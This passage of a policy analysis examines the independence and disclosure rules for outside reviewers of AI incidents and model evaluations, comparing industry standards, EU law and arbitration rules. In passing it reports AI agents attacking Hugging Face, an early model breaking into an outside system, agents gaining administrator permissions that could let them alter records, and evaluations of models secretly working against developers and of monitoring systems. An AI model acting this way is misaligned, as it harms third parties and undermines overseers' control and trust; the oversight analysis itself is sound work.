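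Enron's auditor had a comparable conflict of interest, and American law now limits such conflicts for auditors. No such law applies to Accenture. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for evaluators that have no other significant business with the developer.

Anthropic chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but the firm still has an interest in selling AI products. Accenture is not known to have investigated any of Anthropic's incidents. Its relationship with Anthropic could still affect what the public learns about them, because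 Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to report incidents.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of the agreements is for an incident review, and each sets different terms. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain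 how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but readers of its findings would still want to know about the offer.

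METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as its example.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Control over interviews is especially hard for an outsider to account for, because an engineer who thinks a safeguard is useless may never meet the assessors, and they would have no reason to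 record that they had not spoken to her. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the critics, arguing that the new terms would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with the Hugging Face review, and OpenAI said it dismissed them over improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, and it may have had good reason to dismiss them. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

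OpenAI defended its terms as a balance between deep access and the need for security and confidentiality. It said that it had developed its procedures with input from the assessors and that the field had not yet standardised its norms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman called outside opinions on safety work "increasingly important and valuable" on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's explanation may justify some of the limits, but it does not reconcile them with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Thezvi welcomes the assessments and thinks the four groups were well chosen, but concludes that the assessments do not fulfil that promise.

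### Who has worked for whom

METR has taken part in most of these engagements. It has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In May 2026 it published a report on 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour at major developers, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and non-public information. The table lists other known roles since October 2025. It is probably incomplete because it relies on what the reviewers, developers and press have made public.

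| Reviewer | Developer | Incident reviews | Evaluations of models, safeguards or risk reports | Known payment or business ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack, July–August 2026 | Review of methods for the gpt-oss models, October 2025; GPT-5.6 Sol before release, June 2026; stress test of internal monitoring, October 2026; largest reinforcement learning run, agreed November 2026 | No fee for the incident review; about $400,000 of credits |
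| METR | Anthropic | Incidents during hacking tests, from September 2026 | Reviews of risk reports, October 2025 and March, May, October and November 2026; stress test of internal monitoring, March 2026; Claude Opus 5.5 before release, September 2026; employee-like access from October 2026 | METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
| Redwood Research | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack, through Greenblatt | Stress test of internal monitoring with METR, October 2026 | No OpenAI fee for the incident review |
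| Irregular | Anthropic | Parallel inquiry into the first three incidents | Ran the test environment in which they occurred | Evaluation partner |
| Accenture | Anthropic | None known | Embedded evaluation, announced September 2026 | Anthropic pays; business partners since before the evaluation work |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | None known | Pilot review, then a review of a chapter of the August 2026 risk report | None known |
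| Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI | None known | Assessments agreed in November 2026 | Reported takeover interest in Goodfire |

When METR's staff began the Hugging Face review, METR had published at least two other pieces of work on OpenAI's models within the previous year. It had published at least four on Anthropic's models and safeguards before it began reviewing Anthropic's incidents. Only the incident reviews required METR to establish what had gone wrong in a particular case. Counting all of its engagements therefore overstates its experience investigating incidents, but not its contact with the two companies.

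Some of METR's earlier work concerned the same models. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol about two weeks before agents running on that model took part in the Hugging Face attack. In March it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. A METR investigator who concluded that better testing would have revealed such behaviour might have to criticise METR's own tests or reviews. Nothing suggests that this influenced METR's findings, and knowing the models probably helped its staff to work quickly. Readers need to know about this earlier work to judge either effect.

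METR has sometimes made its dealings with a developer unusually easy to follow. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report and then a revised draft, published both assessments and explained how they differed. METR (2026) did the same for a report on automated research in May. In the Hugging Face case, the public has only the final version, after OpenAI's comments and the researchers' edits.

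### The dispute over METR's ties

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to pay for incident investigations, so it should not need developers' fees.

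This answers only part of the objection. An investor in Anthropic could give money to METR without being an AI company or an AI executive, and a friendship with an Anthropic employee involves no funding. The AFP report of the criticism, published in The Straits Times, does not name the investors or employees, so readers cannot tell how close the ties are. METR could settle much of this by naming any major donors who hold shares in Anthropic and describing its investigators' personal and professional ties to the company.

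Under an arrangement between Anthropic and METR, the six embedded evaluators keep their material from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may also make it harder for someone who wants to keep a good relationship with the company to influence the embedded team. It does not change the incentives of METR's leaders, who need Anthropic's consent for both the embedded evaluation and the other projects.

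METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its November review, METR accepted the company's view that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would have had little reason to publish that. One disagreement does not show how METR would treat an incident that embarrassed Anthropic, and METR's report on the hacking incidents would be a better test.

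## Which independence and disclosure rules already apply to reviewers of AI developers?

Most rules on the independence of AI developers' reviewers are voluntary, and either the reviewers or the developers wrote them. For example, METR's November review of Anthropic came with answers to a checklist about METR's own conflicts of interest, though no law required them. The checklist is part of AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The European Union has official rules, and American states have begun to legislate, but lawmakers have paid more attention to evaluations of models than to investigations of incidents.

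### The clauses of AEF-1

Transluce's *Governance* dates AEF-1 to December 2025 and describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum behind AEF-1, and later became one of OpenAI's four assessors, so the standard comes from the people it is meant to restrain. That is broadly true of the IBA's guidelines too, which lawyers wrote for a profession made up largely of lawyers, but it is still a reason to read AEF-1's clauses closely.

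Under Section 2.2, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, so OpenAI could not present its own subsidiary as an independent evaluator. The clause does not rule out a fee, unless the evaluator relies on it so heavily that it amounts to control.

Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More specific points cover shares that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator and shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. The checklist also has a question about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

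AEF-1 combines a general duty with set questions, much as UNCITRAL's code for arbitrators does. The general duty may cover a tie that none of the questions mentions, but the evaluator then has to decide whether the tie is relevant, and may have an interest in deciding that it isn't.

The standard's full title refers to "AI evaluations". An evaluator normally tests a model or a safeguard, while the team at OpenAI in August had to reconstruct what agents had done over several weeks. That team could have answered the same questions about shares and employment, but the title would cover such work more clearly if it also mentioned investigations.

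### What the checklist misses

The most detailed criticism of the forum is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), which traces the money and people that connect the forum's members to AI companies. Billionaires who invest in the companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and staff move between all of these organisations. The chief executive of one forum member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman mapped these connections with extensive help from AI and does not claim that the map is complete.

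People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December, Bak-Coleman searched the standard for loopholes and found several (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026).

The employment question is the easiest to fault because it covers only simultaneous work. An evaluator who left OpenAI last month, or who starts there next month, could truthfully answer no. In its November review, for example, METR answered no while one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

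However, Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. The set question did not elicit this tie, but METR reported it anyway, as the general duty in section 2.4 requires. His example therefore shows a badly worded question more than a reviewer hiding something. Disclosure may still not be enough for a tie like this. Someone who hopes to join a company within months has more to lose from a harsh finding than someone who left it a year ago, and a reader cannot tell how much that person shaped the review.

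In a second example, less favourable to METR, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's May report, which assessed OpenAI and other developers. The AEF-1 checklist published with the report did not include his former job. Bak-Coleman also found that a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and was listed as a contributor to the company's document on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Bak-Coleman does not show that either man's past work changed a finding.

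Disclosure rules in other fields routinely cover past interests. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry in the preceding three years. This includes consultancy and strategic advice, even if unpaid and without a formal contract. Adding a period of years and a mention of job offers to AEF-1's question could close much of the gap.

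The clause on control has a different weakness, because it applies only to the developer under evaluation. Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaching section 2.2, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor that invests in an evaluator might prefer a harsh report, so the tie would worry OpenAI more than its critics, but a neutral reader should want to know about it too.

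Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap on family ties with the example of a founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it. The clause on family shares does not mention siblings, whereas the IBA's guidelines count siblings and parents as close family. The general duty ought to cover the sister's shares, since few people would think them irrelevant. Friendships and ties between colleagues are harder to write into a checklist, particularly in a field where most specialists have met. UNCITRAL had a similar problem with arbitrators and chose to exclude trivial links instead of defining friendship.

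### Donors and the hope of returning

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but Bak-Coleman's objection is about donors with less direct ties to the companies. In his example, a father invests in his children's AI company and also funds the charity that backs its evaluator. Even then, the evaluator can truthfully say that the company pays it nothing.

Redwood Research, whose chief scientist worked on the Hugging Face investigation, has a funder in a comparable position. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies listing their shares. AI safety groups may receive more money if the listings raise more, so a damning report on a company about to list could reduce the money available to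 the whole field, including the group that wrote it.

Bak-Coleman expects critics to point out that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. These donors no longer profit personally, but the charity has more to give away when the shares rise, so the evaluator's budget is still linked to the company's value.

Funding for outside evaluators also comes from few sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 from outside. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The same philanthropic, corporate and government sources fund these evaluators more often than chance would explain.

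This supports Bak-Coleman's description of the field, but not his stronger claim that its evaluations are captured. The study counts funders but does not compare the findings of evaluators with different funders, and it can include only disclosed funding. It does establish that losing one major funder could hurt an evaluator badly, since there are few others to approach.

A reviewer's hope of being invited back is even harder to disclose usefully. An evaluator who offends a developer may lose access to its models. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the website LessWrong, even describes evaluators as the developers' subordinates for this reason. METR's staff admitted in their Hugging Face report that they faced a form of this pressure.

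A checklist can do little about a pressure that nearly every evaluator feels, because almost all of them would give the same answer. But evaluators differ in how often they have worked for a developer, what share of their projects involve it, and whether they are negotiating another project with it. They could disclose all of this in a paragraph.

METR has its own test for conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in the assessment after reading them. This is close to the IBA's test for removing an arbitrator, except that METR applies the test to itself. Anthony Bingham also judged for himself whether he had a conflict of interest, and concluded that he did not.

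### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum went beyond AEF-1 in an open letter on 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies should have outsiders examine "any significant incidents of real-world harm" as well as their systems and safeguards. This clearly covers reviews of incidents that caused serious harm. It is less clear whether it covers near misses, such as agents escaping from a test but being stopped before they reach anyone else's computers.

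The letter bars AI companies from owning, governing or having other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them. Accenture would probably fail the last condition because it is Anthropic's business partner. Evaluators may accept payment, but no payment or other reward may depend on what they find. They must also disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest, though the letter sets no look-back period and names nobody to rule on disputes.

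The forum's conditions on publication are more detailed. Evaluators should have full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may request redactions for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The forum also wants evaluators to explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees, much as a dissenting opinion does in an arbitral award.

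Some of OpenAI's November agreements fall short of these terms. For example, the letter calls for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but NPR reports that if an employee outside OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

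The letter's condition on retaliation comes closest to addressing the hope of return. It asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering, but does not say where the money would come from. It also protects only the evaluators, although an investigation depends on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that one of them said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

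The signatories, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed in a personal capacity, but several run or work for organisations that would gain access and funding if companies agreed to the conditions. This does not make the conditions wrong, but it means that the forum's proposals protect evaluators from developers better than they protect the public from biased evaluators.

### What the developers have promised

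According to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, many developers had already signed looser commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to support outside evaluations of their models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists "robust methodological independence" among the benefits of such assessments. The phrase refers to checking a result with a second method, which a reviewer with close ties to the company could do.

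The criteria that Anthropic published in October rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it. According to Clubic, evaluators must also have expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. METR, at least, may publish findings about incidents without Anthropic's approval.

These criteria concern present ties, and Anthropic decides who meets them. They also treat repeat work very differently than arbitration does. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). SecureBio is in that position. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom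 to publish once it finishes its current review.

Anthropic has good reason to be cautious, since a careless evaluator could leak secrets to a competitor or a criminal. But the arrangement gives an evaluator an incentive to please Anthropic while Anthropic can block its report. The IBA's guidelines treat repeat appointments as a reason to disclose more, whereas Anthropic's tiers make them the way a reviewer earns its freedom. If Anthropic promoted an evaluator after three gentle reports, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was rewarding the gentle reports or careful handling of secrets.

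OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessment in September. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, OpenAI accepts four categories of such assessment, including investigations of critical misalignment incidents. The principles call for competent, independent evaluators, a scope agreed in advance, and access that respects legal, security and intellectual property limits. Reuters reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and to control their findings, while developers protect sensitive information.

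A scope agreed in advance works better for testing a model than for an investigation, because investigators seldom know at the start where the evidence will lead. The team at OpenAI in August agreed on seven questions and could not pursue others. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has a similar limitation if applied to incidents. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly, but after an incident, the most important fact may be one the developer has made no claim about.

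Reuters also learned of proposals to stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make the evaluator less independent. An evaluator with four developers as clients can risk annoying one of them. If it may work inside only one, it depends on that company for all of its embedded work, which is the kind of dependence that counted against Bingham.

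### American accords and bills

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary. NPR found that evaluators still had no uniform rules and faced potential conflicts of interest with far more powerful companies, and CNBC noted that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open.

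A developer can therefore largely decide for itself what the pledge means. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi finds this plausible, even though he thinks the same agreements break Sam Altman's earlier and stronger promise. The accord refers to safety practices in general, so a company could honour it without asking an outsider to investigate an incident.

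California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law does not define independence for the evaluators, so a developer could comply by naming one with close ties to it. It also does not require an outsider to investigate the incidents.

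Two other Californian bills dealt with the reviewers more directly. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Applicants would have had to show their independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could have revoked the licence of a body that lost that independence. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for anyone to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. This is weaker than a right to challenge, because the person complaining cannot insist on a ruling, but it would still have given outsiders more than any of the voluntary rules do. Both bills concerned certification and audits, so it is unclear whether either would have covered a team hired once to investigate an incident.

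Congress could override some state rules. thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on advanced AI, and considers it stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than no law, because it would override so much state law. If Congress passed a similar bill, the rules that protect a reviewer's independence might depend on whether and how the federal law covered reviewers.

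A lawsuit may test the companies' accounts before a statute does. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. The state can seek documents and testimony, and could use them to check what OpenAI gave its reviewers, as the shareholders' lawyers did with Oracle's committee.

### The European rules

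The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with it by following its voluntary code of practice. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They may do without these evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no one suitable. The second exception is sensible in a field with few experts, although the developer conducts the search.

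Developers include the evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows, in their own risk reports to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The office has considered what independence should mean in practice, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

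After a serious incident, the code requires the developer to report to the authorities within set deadlines and include an analysis of the causes, which the developer may carry out itself. A European developer might therefore need an independent evaluator before releasing a model, but could still investigate any harm the model caused without involving an independent investigator.

The AI Act is stricter about its scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Panel members must be independent of every AI provider, which avoids the gap in AEF-1 on control by competitors. They may not take instructions from anyone. Each must file a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must actively manage conflicts of interest. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf, for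 instance after a panel alert.

Those experts could in principle examine a model that had caused an incident, and the developer would not choose them. But the Act gives neither the developer nor the victims a procedure for objecting to a particular expert. A reader who spotted a problem in a declaration could only tell the AI Office.

### The same reviewer under different rules

Suppose an investigator of an OpenAI incident had advised the company two years earlier, had since worked on three of its evaluations, and hoped to work on a fourth. If she were an arbitrator, she would have to disclose the advice under the IBA's guidelines and every earlier appointment under UNCITRAL's code. A party to the case could then ask for her removal.

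She could answer AEF-1's employment question without mentioning the advice, so she would have to decide for herself whether the general duty covered it. Under the open letter, she would have to disclose and mitigate any potential conflict, with no date after which old work stops mattering. If OpenAI had adopted Anthropic's criteria, she would be excluded only if she owned shares in the company or had come to depend on it. The AI Act would apply only if the EU had appointed her, and she would then have trouble showing that she was independent of all providers.

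The widest difference, shown in the last column of the table, is that arbitrators disclose to someone who can act on the information, while AI reviewers, if they disclose at all, mostly do so to readers who can only decide how much to believe them.

| Rules | Duty to inquire | Look-back period | Repeat engagements | Continuing disclosure | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA guidelines for arbitrators | Reasonable enquiries; not knowing is no excuse for failing to make them | Three years for many ties | Disclosure of two or more appointments by a party | Until the proceedings end | A party may object, normally within thirty days |
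| UNCITRAL code for investment arbitrators | All reasonable efforts, including conflict checks | Five years for relationships and appointments | Disclosure of every appointment by a party or its lawyers | Throughout the case | A party may object under the arbitration rules that apply |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators answer set questions about shares and staff | None in the employment question | No set question about the hope of returning, by Bak-Coleman's reading | Answers accompany individual reports | Public criticism |
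| Open letter of September 2026 | Evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts; no search described | None | No rule, but funding should survive unflattering findings | General transparency; no schedule | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI supports disclosure of conflicts; Anthropic lists ties that disqualify | Anthropic's test covers present ties | Can bring wider access and publication rights at Anthropic | No schedule announced | No route announced for outsiders; the developer selects |
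| EU AI Act, scientific panel | Experts declare their interests and the AI Office manages conflicts | None in the Act | No limit in the Act | Declarations are public | No objection procedure in the Act |

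## Would arbitral disclosure and challenge rules work for AI incident panels?

No AI developer or evaluator is publicly known to have adopted arbitral rules for incident reviews, so any judgement about how such rules would work rests on analogy. Disclosure rules look easier to copy than challenge rules, because reviewers can disclose their ties on their own, while a challenge needs someone with a right to object and someone else to rule on the objection.

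### The case for copying the rules

Disclosure would take most reviewers very little work. METR's *Featured Research* already dates the organisation's assessments and marks whether a company was involved, so METR could copy much of a disclosure letter from its website. A firm of Accenture's size would have to search far more client records, but it also has more ties that readers might want to know about.

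Repeat engagements are common enough to justify the effort. METR had assessed OpenAI's models many times before its staff investigated the Hugging Face attack. SecureBio, which Anthropic chose to review part of its risk report, has also tested several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers may learn of a tie long after they have read the findings. When OpenAI agreed to the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July 2026, METR and Redwood Research were already doing another job there. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each had sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. That work ran from 21 July to 11 August, and they published a summary on 22 October, eight weeks after the incident report. An arbitrator whose colleague was working for one of the parties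 during the case would have to tell both sides straight away.

Arbitral rules would also change who decides whether a tie matters. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in its reports any that it has not mitigated. If METR thinks it has dealt with a conflict, readers may never hear of it. Under the IBA guidelines, by contrast, arbitrators who disclose a tie are assumed to think themselves impartial, and they disclose it so that the parties can decide whether they agree (Aceris Law, *Comparison of 2014 and 2024 IBA Guidelines*, 2024).

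### Who could object?

In the grain dispute, the shipowner can object to the surveyor as a party to the case. An AI incident review has no second party. OpenAI holds the veto over assessors' team members that Mother Jones criticised. Arbitral rules would have to give a similar power to someone who wants the review to be strict.

An organisation harmed by the incident is the closest equivalent to the shipowner. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and good reason to watch for a reviewer who was too close to OpenAI. It also had an interest in the findings, because a report that dwelt on its weak security would embarrass it. Shipowners have selfish motives too, and arbitral rules deal with this by having someone else rule on the objection, so Hugging Face's interest is no reason to deny it a say.

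The number of outsiders harmed varies, though, from none to several. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents also ran code on a server rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Wijk and colleagues left out the names of other outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. Such organisations could object to the reviewers only if the developer told them that they were affected and who the reviewers would be.

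A regulator could object even after a near miss, and over time it would learn which reviewers had worked for which developers. But the regulator may have its own ties to reviewers. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and it also receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. If the AI Office had to rule on an objection to a METR investigator, it would be judging its own contractor, so it would have to disclose the contract and let another body decide.

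The developer's independent directors could act within a day and see engagements that must stay secret. But they would make poor opponents because they owe their duties to the company, which usually benefits from a mild report. They would be more useful for checking a reviewer's confidential disclosures against the company's records.

A public comment period would be the cheapest option and might uncover the most conflicts of interest. Joe Bak-Coleman, for example, traced evaluators' ties to AI companies without any right to see their files. But comments could be repetitive or malicious, and a small nonprofit might spend much of a short investigation answering them.

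These options work best in combination. Harmed organisations and a regulator could have the formal right to object, while members of the public could send them information. The regulator would have to read what the public sent, but the panel would answer only the objections that a harmed organisation or the regulator took up. If the regulator objected, someone else would have to rule on the objection.

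### Few experts and secret clients

CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, so strict rules on ties to AI companies might leave nobody to investigate. Maritime and commodity arbitration also have few arbitrators to choose from, and those trades accept repeat appointments that would look suspicious elsewhere. The IBA acknowledged when it revised its guidelines that specialised fields like these make it hard to decide how strict the guidelines should be.

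The comparison with arbitration supports keeping reviewers who have ties to the party under review, but not leaving those ties undisclosed. Grain traders accept their trade's customs by contract, whereas Hugging Face signed nothing with METR, and a newspaper reader doesn't know how often METR works with OpenAI. A small pool of reviewers is a reason to require strong grounds for removing one, and an equally good reason to require disclosure, because the same reviewers will be chosen repeatedly.

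Developers also cause part of the shortage of qualified reviewers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access only to METR, so METR's staff will soon know Anthropic's systems better than any rival reviewer could. Anthropic could later truthfully say that nobody else was qualified to investigate, much as Knowles did about construction arbitrators.

Instead of being removed, a reviewer could stay on the panel and leave certain questions to someone else, which would keep more experts available. Evaluators already do this with individual staff. Apollo Research's *Our norms*, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on Apollo's evaluations of that company. In the Hugging Face case, someone from outside METR could have judged whether METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol should have revealed the behaviour that followed.

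Confidentiality is a more difficult objection, because a reviewer may not be free to say whom it has worked for. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts sensitive information, including METR's relationships with AI labs, into six levels.

Whether these rules would work depends on whose secret the reviewer would have to disclose. If the reviewer has done confidential work for the developer under review, that developer can waive confidentiality. For example, OpenAI could let METR say that it was testing an unreleased model without naming the model. If OpenAI refused, METR could report the refusal, as Apollo is allowed to do under the terms thezvi quotes.

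Confidential work for a competitor is harder to disclose, because the competitor has no reason to allow it. The reviewer could disclose "a current engagement with another developer" without naming the developer. Readers would learn that a tie exists but could not tell whether the other company stood to gain from a harsh report. A reviewer who could not disclose even that should decline the review, as an arbitrator would.

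### Objecting without stopping the work

The Hugging Face investigators arrived at OpenAI on the evening of the day they agreed terms. Under the IBA's thirty-day limit, an objector would have had until 28 August, two days after the report came out. The Model Law's fifteen-day limit would have ended on 13 August, after two of the three visits. If incident panels copied either limit unchanged, someone could object after most of the work was done.

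A pause would be worse because evidence can disappear. The agents' workspaces sometimes reset themselves, which wiped small parts of many transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that ran their message board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. They could have edited or deleted messages, although the investigators thought this unlikely.

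Both problems arose before OpenAI invited any outsiders, so a challenge would not have caused them. But they show that a developer should copy its records as soon as it discovers an incident, without waiting for a panel. Once it has, the reviewers can start work while others examine their ties. Interviews are more urgent, because employees forget things and some leave.

A workable rule might give people three days to object after the first disclosure, and a week after they learn of any later tie. The panel would keep working in the meantime. If an objection succeeded, the remaining reviewers would recheck whatever the departing member had written. The three-day limit would have expired on 1 August, before the second visit. These periods are a suggestion, and a larger incident might justify longer ones.

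Short time limits will not stop tactical objections. Under the IBA's rules, parties must make their own reasonable enquiries, and Fenwick Elliott's *The IBA Rules on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration 2024* expects this to reduce cynical attacks on arbitrators in the middle of a case. That standard would be reasonable for a regulator but harsh for a small company still rebuilding its hacked servers. A published list of common ties would help more. Aceris Law reproduces the IBA's explanation that its own lists were meant partly to prevent unnecessary challenges by showing everyone in advance which situations matter.

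### A report that binds nobody

It may seem excessive to apply rules designed for binding awards to an incident report, which OpenAI, Hugging Face and everyone else may ignore.

But people do act on these reports. OpenAI's account of the attack drew partly on the outside investigation. METR's *Updates* records that on 30 September, five weeks after the report, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. Senators deciding whether to regulate AI agents cannot inspect a thousand transcripts themselves, so they have to rely on people who have.

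The lack of binding force matters more for the remedy. Nobody can set aside an incident report the way a court can set aside an arbitral award, and withdrawing the report could remove accurate findings along with doubtful ones. If a tie came to light after publication, the reviewers could add a dated note saying which sections it affected. In a serious case, a second team could examine the same evidence, if the developer had kept it.

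### The wish to be invited back

Disclosure helps least with reviewers' need for future access. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, have felt unable to share honest criticism of AI labs beyond a few trusted people. She thinks the main causes are confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power. Listing past engagements would reveal this pressure but not reduce it, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that readers would discount the findings too little.

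Arbitral rules are also weak on later dealings between a panel and the party it reviewed, because the duty to disclose normally ends with the award. METR and OpenAI signed their next agreement on 16 November, less than twelve weeks after the incident report. People who relied on the report would want to know about that agreement, though it is not evidence that METR softened its findings.

The rules could also require reviewers to list any new work for the developer on the report's web page for two years, and require the developer to name reviewers it had turned down or stopped using. Without the developer's list, outsiders would not see when a reviewer lost access after a harsh report. After ten or twenty incidents, they could check whether critical reviewers were invited back less often. This would only measure the pressure on reviewers to be lenient. Removing that pressure would require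 changing who controls the invitations.

### METR's record under the IBA's thresholds

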